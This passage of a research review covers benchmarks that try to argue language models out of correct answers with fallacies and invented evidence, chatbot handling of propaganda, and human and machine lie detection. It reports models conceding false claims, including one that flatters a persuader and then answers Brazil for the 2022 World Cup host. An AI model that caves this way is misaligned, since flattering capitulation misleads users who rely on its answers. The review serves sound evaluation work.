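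They did vary relationships while keeping the scenes the same, and the effects were smaller. GPT-4-Turbo showed awareness in 22% of scenes when talking to family, 25% with friends, 29% with strangers and 30% when its character had the higher rank. The lower rates with family and friends fit the idea that trust makes a model less likely to object, whether or not it also makes the model less likely to notice.

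#### Reasoning training and the inside of a model

DeepSeek-V3 has the same architecture and pretraining data as DeepSeek-R1 but lacks R1's extra training in reasoning. V3's awareness rate was 37.0%, compared with 52.7% for R1. In conversation alone, the rates were 18.8% for V3 and 36.0% for R1. Reasoning training therefore seems to make models more likely to point out a fault without being asked.

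It may also make them more likely to raise faults that aren't there. On SmartyPat-Bench, the collection of Reddit jokes, R1 did worse than V3 at detecting fallacies, and most models' errors on that test were false alarms. A model that raised more objections in general would score higher on ISFallacy.

Niu and colleagues also tested whether the training that makes chatbots helpful and agreeable reduces their awareness. Llama 3 8B's rate rose from 3.8% before that training to 9.0% after it. This doesn't settle the question, because a model without the training only continues text and is poor at conversation of any kind.

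Niu and colleagues looked for the causes of these failures inside a 14-billion-parameter relative of R1, which they had answer 100 scenes five times each. In 89% of the scenes, the five answers were consistent in whether they recognized the fallacy. The model's activations, the numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next, were nearly identical across the five answers in the early layers. They differed more in the later layers, especially when the answers disagreed about the fallacy. The researchers conclude that the failures come from late-stage reasoning rather than misreading the scene.

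That reading is possible, but the difference in later layers could also come from wording. Those layers play a large part in choosing the next word, so two answers with different wording should differ there anyway, and answers that disagree about a fallacy will usually differ more in wording than answers that agree. The comparison would be more convincing if it matched answers for wording. It also rests on few cases, since only about 11 of the 100 scenes produced inconsistent answers.

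### Arguing a model out of its answer

A test of resistance doesn't depend on what a model chooses to mention. It checks whether a bad argument changes the model's answer.

An early example is LOGICOM, described in *How susceptible are LLMs to Logical Fallacies?* (Payandeh, Pluth and colleagues, 2023). GPT-3.5 tried to persuade another model of 200 claims on controversial topics, such as whether it should be illegal to declaw a cat. In some debates, a helper model rewrote GPT-3.5's arguments to include fallacies. GPT-4 accepted 67% of the claims when the persuader used fallacies and 37% when it didn't. When GPT-3.5 was the target, it accepted 37% and 29%.

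The abstract reports that fallacies convinced the two models 69% and 41% more often, but the rates work out to 81% and 28%. A bigger problem is that these topics have no right answer, so a model that changes its position on declawing hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

#### The LoFa measure

Shen and colleagues avoided that problem in their benchmark, LoFa, by arguing against correct answers to 1,952 factual questions. After two screening steps, they give a model up to three arguments built on one of ten fallacies.

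Shen and colleagues call the score after k arguments LFR@k. Suppose a model answers 400 of 500 questions correctly and resists the bare false claim on 350 of them. After three arguments, it still answers 280 of those 350 correctly and responds "don't know" to 20. Its LFR@3 is (280 + 20) / 350, or about 86%, because "don't know" counts as resisting.

The screening drops any question on which a model changes its answer in response to the bare claim. Models that are easily swayed lose many questions this way and are tested only on the answers they are least likely to change. Different models are therefore tested on different questions, and the scores make the easily swayed ones look more resistant than they are.

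The next table gives LFR@3 as a percentage. The averages come from the results for the four question sets because the paper's summary rows contain errors. For GPT-4, those rows mostly repeat the scores from one set.

| Model | Equivocation | Straw man | Appeal to authority | Circular reasoning | All ten fallacies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26 | 44 | 59 | 77 | 62 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 20 | 45 | 72 | 83 | 70 |
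| Llama 3.1 405B | 29 | 57 | 80 | 93 | 77 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56 | 59 | 40 | 70 | 66 |
| GPT-4 | 80 | 78 | 67 | 89 | 84 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 87 | 85 | 80 | 93 | 89 |

The Llama models were most vulnerable to equivocation, which changes a word's meaning partway through an argument. One example argued that oxygen in the Earth's crust doesn't count as abundant because it is locked up in rock, while "true" abundance means standing alone, like gold in a vault. The GPT models were most vulnerable to appeals to authority.

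Shen and colleagues conclude that resistance improves consistently with model size. That holds for the average of the Llama models, but not for equivocation, where the 405-billion-parameter model did barely better than the 8-billion-parameter one. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) also cites earlier work in which larger models and reasoning models were harder to persuade. Size is not the only factor, though. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini had robustness scores of 93% to 100% after additional training, while Llama 3.3 70B scored between 0% and 46%.

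#### Bad reasoning or invented evidence

GPT-4 correctly answered that the first train in America ran in 1830, and kept that answer when the persuader only disagreed. It changed its answer after reading about a white paper from the fictitious "National Transportation Heritage Foundation", which a Harvard department had supposedly endorsed.

On the Bayesian account, a credible report of new research should shift a listener's belief. GPT-4 wrongly treated the report as credible, which is more a failure to check evidence than a failure to see a flaw in reasoning. The same problem affects the other fallacies, because the model that wrote the arguments could use invented facts for all of them, such as the claim that silicon makes up 55.4% of the crust.

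To show that the fallacies themselves cause the harm, Shen and colleagues would need a comparison in which the persuader presents the same invented facts without a fallacy. LoFa has right answers but doesn't include this comparison. LOGICOM did compare fallacious arguments with ordinary ones, but on questions that had no right answers.

Step-by-step reasoning helped GPT-4 resist fallacies when the flaw was visible in the argument. On one question set, it raised resistance to most fallacies by 7 to 13 points, with the largest gain against straw men. Resistance to appeals to authority fell by about 2 points, which makes sense because reasoning alone can't show whether a cited foundation exists.

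The scores also depend on which model writes the arguments. DeepSeek-R1 wrote them in the main test. When Shen and colleagues retested three models with arguments written by GPT-4, those models were 3 to 12 points more resistant on average. LoFa has no human baseline, the newest model it tested for resistance dates from December 2024, and nobody seems to have repeated the test with models from 2026.

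### Seeing through a trick and giving in anyway

A model can recognise a fallacy and still accept its conclusion, or reject the conclusion without recognising the fallacy. In a LoFa debate, Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered that Qatar hosted the 2022 World Cup. The persuader argued that Brazil was the real host because its fans and football culture gave the tournament its soul. "I see what you're doing here!" the model replied, and explained that "host" normally means the country that organises the event.

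The persuader then redefined hosting as supplying players, and after that as controlling broadcasts. The model called the persuader "a master of semantic pivots", praised its creativity and conceded that Brazil was hosting "in a sense". When asked the original question again, the model answered Brazil, even though it had precisely identified the equivocation.

An ISFallacy scene shows the reverse. One speaker proposes philosophy lessons in high schools, and another replies that someone without systematic training in philosophy can hardly judge the matter. The model, playing the first speaker, kept defending the proposal, but only by citing the benefits of philosophy lessons. It did not point out that the reply had attacked the person instead of the proposal.

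The attack failed this time because this second model already had a position and stuck to it. Sticking to it in the same way would have made the model ignore a good objection too. If it had started without a position, it might have accepted the attack. Niu and colleagues don't report how often models agreed to do what the speaker wanted, so ISFallacy can't show how often unnoticed fallacies change a decision.

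It is also unclear how far the World Cup model's belief changed. The model may still have represented Qatar as the organiser and answered under the definition the two had ended up with. A simple check would be to ask the question again in a new conversation, or to ask which country built the stadiums. Cai (2026), in *Benchmarking Factual Robustness of LLMs via Multi-conversation Persuasion*, tries to separate stating a falsehood as fact from merely going along with it, though only for 50 facts and one model.

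Conceding is often the worse failure for a user. If someone already believes a bad argument, a chatbot that spots the flaw but compliments their creativity and then agrees does little to help them.

### Propaganda put to public chatbots

Public chatbots can search the web, which none of these experiments allowed. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test that NPR ran in July 2026 with NewsGuard, a company that tracks false news. They chose 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025, and wrote two questions about each. One was neutral, roughly "Did this happen?", and the other assumed the story was true, like the trick questions with false premises.

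NewsGuard put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude. NPR entered them into Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yandex, and also examined the AI summaries that the first three display above their links. It checked three things in each AI answer:

- whether the answer began with an accurate yes or no, or challenged the false premise
- whether it accurately analysed the premise or the sources at any point
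- whether it reached the right conclusion

An answer counted as a debunk if it passed all three checks, as a complete failure if it failed all three, and as muddled otherwise.

The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. All six rejected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had actually shelled. The AI summaries debunked the stories less often, though still in a majority of cases overall. Google's summaries usually did, but Bing's usually didn't.

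NPR also found that the chatbots left false stories completely unchallenged less often than the search engines did, while the AI summaries did so more often than the search engines. The chatbots' lead is more impressive because the standard for search engines was generous. A search engine passed if its first page had one relevant and accurate link, whether or not a reader would have clicked on it.

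Some of the muddled answers contained useful warnings. Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, but added in the sixth paragraph of its answer that it could find no official confirmation. Google objected that many of its "failed" answers gave helpful context and links, and that few users ask such questions.

Fifteen stories are too few for a precise ranking, and all of them were false, so the test can't show how often a chatbot would reject a true report. Nobody asked people to judge the same stories, so there is no human baseline. A digital literacy expert gave NPR only an impression, that a teacher would be "ecstatic" if students using a search engine got three-quarters of such questions right.

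Refusals also complicate the scoring of public chatbots. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of responses in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. It also reports that the chatbots had stopped declining to answer. If refusals count as failures, the failure rate fell from 49% to 35%.

#### Looking up a story and judging an argument

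A chatbot can reject a false news story without examining any reasoning. If a reliable outlet has investigated the monastery, the chatbot only has to find the article and rely on it instead of the Russian version. Its success then depends largely on what is online. According to NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, models begin to cite debunks as they are published, so the company tests claims in the month they are spreading. Research that NPR cites likewise found more errors on topics with many questionable sources and few reliable ones.

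Search results can also mislead a chatbot. NewsGuard found that DeepSeek, when asked in Mandarin how many people had signed a petition to impeach Taiwan's president, repeated a false figure of more than a third of the population and cited the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Asked a similar question in NPR's test, ChatGPT pointed out that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media rather than audited data. That answer required some judgment about sources, similar to asking whether a cited expert is trustworthy, which is one of Walton's critical questions.

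An unfamiliar argument usually has no article that debunks it. Nobody has fact-checked the comment about two unreliable Hondas, and a search might confirm that both cars broke down. The mistake is generalizing from two cars to a whole brand, and the reader has to judge that step without outside help. A chatbot's performance on NPR's questions about breaking news therefore doesn't establish whether it would notice the flaw in the comment.

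Web access would probably have helped GPT-4 with the history of American trains, since a search for the heritage foundation should have found nothing. It would have helped Llama little in the World Cup debate, because the model already had the correct information about which country built the stadiums and conceded on the meaning of a word.

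## Lie detection: people and models judging true and false accounts

In a lie detection test, people or models judge whether a text's author believes what it says, and the text may contain no bad reasoning. A reader who spotted the hasty generalization in the comment about unreliable Hondas still couldn't tell from it whether the writer had made up the breakdowns.

*Verbal lie detection using Large Language Models* (Loconte, Russo and colleagues, 2023) includes two statements that show how few clues a judge may have. In one, a parent goes to a weekly swimming class with a 16-month-old, who is learning to blow bubbles and use floats. In the other, a parent plans to take an eight-year-old swimming early on Saturday, when the pool is quieter, so that the child can manage the deep end before starting at a new school. Both sound like ordinary family plans, but the second is false because its writer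 had to invent a plan on that topic for the study.

### How researchers know which accounts are true

A fallacy label records a reader's judgment, but a lie label usually comes from how researchers collected the text. This avoids disputes between labellers, but the label is only as good as the method. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, reviewed 289 reports and graded their methods. The main kinds were:

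- **Checkable accounts (12% of reports).** People describe an object, a video or a staged crime, and researchers can compare each statement with what happened.
- **Instructions to lie (38%).** Researchers tell some people to lie and others to be honest, but can't check the individual statements. Liars may borrow from real experiences, and honest people may slip in something false.
- **Inference (26%).** Researchers infer the truth from something else, such as a court's decision or readers' impressions. Readers' impressions are a poor guide because people are bad at spotting lies.

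About a quarter of the reports used the same collections of hotel reviews. The genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor, and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk wrote the fake ones. A program could therefore do well by distinguishing hotel guests from paid workers, since the two groups may write differently even when both are honest.

### How well people do

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 reports covering 24,483 judges. In a typical study, about 40 people with no training or equipment each judged 16 messages from strangers, and most messages were under a minute long. On average, people were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They correctly identified 61% of truths and 47% of lies.

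Few people seem to be much better than this average at detecting lies. Fewer than one in seven groups of judges averaged above 60%. According to Science News' *Lie defectives*, Bond and DePaulo also found that the best individuals scored about 75%, no more than the luckiest guessers would have. Experienced judges did no better than inexperienced ones.

Most of these judges could see or hear the speaker, but losing the voice and face seems to cost people little. In ten experimental comparisons, people judged written transcripts more accurately than silent video. Their accuracy with transcripts didn't differ significantly from their accuracy with sound recordings or with video and sound. What little useful information people pick up seems to come mostly from the words. (A transcript of speech may still differ from a statement that someone had time to write and revise.)

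People might detect lies poorly because they rely on the wrong cues, or because good cues hardly exist. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) tests these two explanations. Relying on the wrong cues seems to be at least part of the problem. Loconte and colleagues' 2023 paper cites a study in which people were told to judge stories only by how detailed they were, and their accuracy ranged from 59% to 79%.

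### Why people lean towards belief

The judges in Bond and DePaulo's review called about 57% of messages true, although usually only half were. The best-known explanation is truth-default theory. In *Truth-Default Theory (TDT)* (2014), the communication researcher Timothy Levine argues that people believe what others tell them unless something makes them suspicious. This habit is sensible because most communication is honest and questioning every sentence would make conversation unworkable, but it also means that people occasionally fall for a lie.

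The theory also helps explain the poor laboratory scores. It holds that the best ways to catch a lie are outside evidence and a confession, and someone judging an isolated statement from a stranger has neither.

Bond and DePaulo emphasise a double standard instead. People excuse their own lies as minor but see other people's as a serious moral failing, so they expect a liar to look anxious and ashamed. Most liars feel little shame about small lies and don't look that way. People are also reluctant to call a statement a lie because doing so implies that the speaker is a liar.

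Another possible explanation is that people believe accounts that are consistent. *The Source of the Truth Bias* reports one experiment that supports this explanation, and three more experiments in which the time available for thinking did not explain changes in the bias. Readers can check a written account for consistency, but a careful liar can easily write a consistent one.

Levine and Street's *Lie–truth judgments* compares truth-default theory with a rival account in which people adapt their judgments to whatever information they have, roughly following Bayes' theorem. The two accounts propose different mental processes but often predict the same behaviour, so people's tendency to believe what they are told is weak evidence for either.

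### Truth bias, lie bias and the share of lies

Researchers usually say that a judge has a truth bias if they call more than half of all statements true, and a lie bias if they call more than half lies. Neither bias measures how well the judge can tell lies from truths. A judge who always says "true" is right 50% of the time when half the statements are lies, and 95% of the time when only 5% are.

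The next table compares this judge with three others. The typical person's figures come from Bond and DePaulo, and the other judges are imaginary. The last three columns show the percentage of all answers that would be right.

| Judge | Truths right | Lies right | Half are lies | 20% are lies | 5% are lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "true" | 100% | 0% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| Always says "lie" | 0% | 100% | 50% | 20% | 5% |
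| Typical person | 61% | 47% | 54% | 58% | 60% |
| Skilled but suspicious | 60% | 80% | 70% | 64% | 61% |

The suspicious judge is much better than the others at telling lies from truths. But when lies are rare, this judge does only slightly better than a typical person and far worse than someone who believes every account.

A fairer score averages the accuracy on truths and the accuracy on lies. Anyone who always gives the same answer scores 50%, whatever the share of lies. Bond and DePaulo used this average, and in any case nearly 90% of their groups had judged equal numbers of truths and lies. Trusting people will be right more often in everyday life than in these experiments because a smaller share of what they hear is lies, even though they are no better at spotting them.

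Outright lies can be uncommon in negotiation messages even when people have good reason to tell them. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players form alliances and eventually have to break them to win. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) counts 842 lies in 17,289 messages from human games, or just under 5%. In one of them, the player playing Russia describes a plan to move an army from Moscow to Warsaw, from where it could attack Austria.

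The count of lies probably understates the deception, because players often prepare a betrayal with cleverly worded messages that aren't outright lies (*More Victories, Less Cooperation*, 2024).

### Classifiers trained on true and false statements

Trained classifiers do much better than people on average. Loconte and colleagues' 2026 review combined results for 3,653 classifiers on 97 datasets and estimated an average accuracy of 74.4% when truths and lies are equally common. On very uneven datasets, though, the classifiers did worse than a program that always gave the more common answer. Where 90% of statements were of one kind, such a program would be right 90% of the time, but the classifiers averaged about 84%.

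People and classifiers usually judge different texts, so comparisons on the same texts are more informative. Loconte, Battaglini and Pietrini, in *Detecting Deception Through Linguistic Cues*, report such a comparison on transcripts of 62 interviews, 30 of them deceptive:

| Judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Laypeople | 54.7% |
| Experts | 59.4% |
| Classifier using signs of real memory and of mental effort | 69.4% |
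| Classifier using automatically extracted language features | 77.3% |

A classifier that used only the signs of real memory, such as sensory detail, did not significantly outperform people. With 62 transcripts, the best classifier's score has a margin of error of about ten points, but even the low end is above both human averages. Von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues also trained a classifier that was more accurate than people (*Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, 2024).

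These comparisons favour the classifiers because they learn from labelled examples of the kind of statement they will judge, while people normally get none. The study in which judges considered only the amount of detail suggests that one useful instruction could remove much of the difference in accuracy.

Loconte and colleagues describe an average of 70–75% as a performance ceiling because methods in which people score statements by hand also reach about 70%. However, some classifiers score above 80% on particular datasets, so the average isn't a strict limit. The small gains from more complex methods support their view better. Models that researchers had trained further for the task, such as BERT, scored 3.5 percentage points higher than simpler statistical classifiers after adjustment for other differences. Large language models, which researchers mostly prompted without further training,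 scored 1.2 points lower. That last result comes from only 12 reports, none found later than March 2025, so it is weak evidence about current models.

### What happens on a new topic

In their 2023 study, Loconte and colleagues trained FLAN-T5, a language model from Google, on true and false statements of three kinds. The opinions were about issues such as abortion, the memories were stories of personal experiences, and the intentions were plans such as the swimming trips. The larger of the two versions they tested had these accuracies:

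| Test statements | Number | Simple word-count classifier | FLAN-T5 trained on the same kind | FLAN-T5 trained on the other two kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions | 2,500 | 76% | 83% | 49% |
| Memories | 5,506 | 58% | 81% | 54% |
| Intentions | 1,640 | 67% | 72% | 56% |

On a kind of statement it had not been trained on, FLAN-T5 did about as well as chance or an untrained person. A version trained on all three kinds at once scored 83%, 80% and 72%, so the model could learn to handle all three, but it needed examples of each.

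The length of the statements may explain this. True opinions and memories were longer on average than false ones; for opinions, the averages were 67 and 51 words. But true intentions were shorter than false ones, averaging 47 words against 54. Intentions would therefore mislead a classifier that had learned from opinions and memories that long statements are usually true.

Concrete wording can also be a sign of honesty in one setting and of lying in another. It was more common in true accounts of memories and intentions, but for opinions it was more common in false ones. People who really held an opinion on abortion tended to write about abstract pros and cons, while people faking one used more concrete words. The classifier probably combined many such cues, so length and concreteness can't explain the whole drop.

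Accuracy can also fall when the topic stays the same. In *Automated verbal credibility assessment of intentions*, Kleinberg, van der Toolen and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier on one group's true and false plans for the weekend. It classified more than 80% of that group's plans correctly but only 63% of a new group's.

The average loss in the 2026 review was smaller, at 4.7 points, perhaps because many of the new datasets resembled the training data. Only 24% of the classifiers in the review had been tested on an independent dataset. For the rest, a high score may not carry over to new writers or topics.

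### Language models asked for a verdict

Like people in these experiments, a prompted model usually has to judge statements without labelled examples. In a 2024 study by Markowitz and Hancock, three early models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Bard) were about as accurate as people but called almost everything true, even when the prompt was meant to encourage suspicion.

In 2025, David Markowitz and Timothy Levine ran 12 experiments with Gemini 1.5 Flash, described in *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*. The model did best when judging accounts of people's feelings about their friends, with 57.7% correct. It leaned towards "true" on these but towards "lie" on videos of students being questioned about cheating. Asking it to judge as an FBI agent or as an undergraduate made no meaningful difference. The more than 19,000 AI participants reported by MSUToday (2025) were all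 the same model, so they don't amount to 19,000 independent judges.

Models that reason before answering can have the same weakness. *Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2025) found that o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, like GPT-4.1, did well on truths and poorly on lies. The paper describes this as a sign of sycophancy, but any tendency to answer "true" would produce the same pattern.

#### Seven theories in the prompt

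In the newest test, from August 2026, Markowitz and Levine (*Theory-Guided Deception Detection*) gave 700 statements to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Each prompt contained the main principles of one of seven theories of deception, and half of the runs also included passages from the theory's main publications. The passages made almost no difference to accuracy, which was 54.5% with them and 54.6% without.

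These scores look like people's, but 416 of the 700 statements were true. A program that always said "true" would have scored 59.4%, higher than the models did with any of the theories. Averaging the accuracy on truths and on lies gives a better picture:

| Theory in the prompt | Judged true | Truths right | Lies right | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details and complications | 47% | 55% | 65% | 60% |
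| Verifiability | 32% | 39% | 78% | 59% |
| Ekman's leakage theory | 56% | 58% | 47% | 52% |
| Four-factor theory | 58% | 60% | 44% | 52% |
| Truth-default theory | 88% | 89% | 13% | 51% |
| Information manipulation theory | 68% | 68% | 31% | 49% |
| Interpersonal deception theory | 59% | 58% | 40% | 49% |

Markowitz and Levine conclude that the theories changed the models' bias far more than their accuracy. The clearest case is truth-default theory, which made the models call nearly everything true. On hotel reviews, half of them fake, the models were 51.6% accurate without the extra passages. They were 73.7% accurate on one set of interviews with students who denied cheating, but 84% of those denials were honest. The average of their accuracy on true statements and their accuracy on false ones was about 51% in both sets, so they were no better at recognising lies in the interviews than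 in the reviews.

The two theories at the top of the table seem to have helped. Both are about things a reader can find in a text. The details theory is that honest accounts contain more details and complications, and the verifiability theory is that honest people mention things someone could check. Ekman's theory is largely about facial expressions, which a transcript doesn't show.

Much of that advantage came from the hotel reviews, where prompts based on either theory reached 71–72% accuracy without the extra passages. In those reviews, the effects of honesty can't be separated from the effects of where the text came from. On opinions about friends, prompts based on the details theory reached only 52%. Every prompt included a theory, so the test doesn't show how the models would have done with a plain question.

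Scores can also differ between studies of the same texts. Markowitz and Levine cite a 2025 study by Miah and colleagues in which models reached nearly 80% accuracy on statements from real court trials. In Markowitz and Levine's own test, accuracy on the trial statements was closer to 60% with most theories. Miah and colleagues found that labelled examples improved accuracy, which could explain some of the difference. The trials were also public, so a model's training data might have included a case and its outcome.

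Prompted models have generally done about as well as untrained people at detecting lies in text, and both do barely better than chance. The 2026 test didn't include the strongest models of late 2026, and two of its four models date from 2024. A stronger model might pick up more from the text, but it would still lack the evidence that usually exposes a lie.

### Wording or intent

Classifiers that beat people seem to rely on statistical patterns in wording. A simple classifier based on word counts correctly labelled 76% of the opinions in Loconte and colleagues' data, although it ignores word order and can't represent what the writer was trying to achieve. FLAN-T5 did better, but its correct answers were also linked to style. The truths and lies it classified correctly differed consistently in length and complexity, while those it got wrong mostly did not. Its failure on new topics also suggests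 that it had not learned a general way to recognise an intention to deceive.

The wording that distinguishes lies from true accounts isn't necessarily accidental. One theory is that inventing a story takes mental effort and leaves liars with less capacity for long or complex sentences, so short, simple statements would be a by-product of lying. The false weekend and swimming plans don't fit this theory well, since liars wrote more about their intentions than honest people did, perhaps because they had prepared too thoroughly.

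Some of the texts may not have been written to deceive. The memories came from a collection of remembered and imagined stories that other researchers had used to study storytelling. A classifier that separates the two may be detecting invention rather than lying.

A detector can judge intent better if it has information beyond the text. In Diplomacy, the board positions help show who would gain from a proposed deal. *Should I Trust You?* looks for offers that seem attractive but would hurt the recipient and benefit the proposer. This is closer to how a wary player reasons, but it depends on knowing the rules and the state of play, and a hotel review comes with no equivalent information.

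For the same reason, a low score doesn't show that a model fails to understand deception. Even a model with a full understanding of what lying is and why people do it could have no way to tell whether a stranger plans to take their daughter swimming on Saturday.

### People who use a detector

In von Schenk and colleagues' experiment, people without the classifier rarely accused anyone of lying. When it was available, only a minority asked for its prediction, but those who did consistently relied on it to make accusations, which in effect reduced their usual reluctance to accuse.

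Letting people overrule a detector doesn't seem to make it more accurate. Loconte (2026), in *Opportunities and Challenges of Automated Verbal Deception Detection*, found that human involvement either reduced the accuracy of the algorithm's predictions or had no effect. People who can spot only half of all lies would have trouble noticing the detector's mistakes.

Following it blindly would also be risky, because most statements outside the laboratory are true. If 5% of statements are lies, a classifier that correctly labels 74% of truths and 74% of lies, close to the average in the 2026 review, would make about seven false accusations for every correct one.
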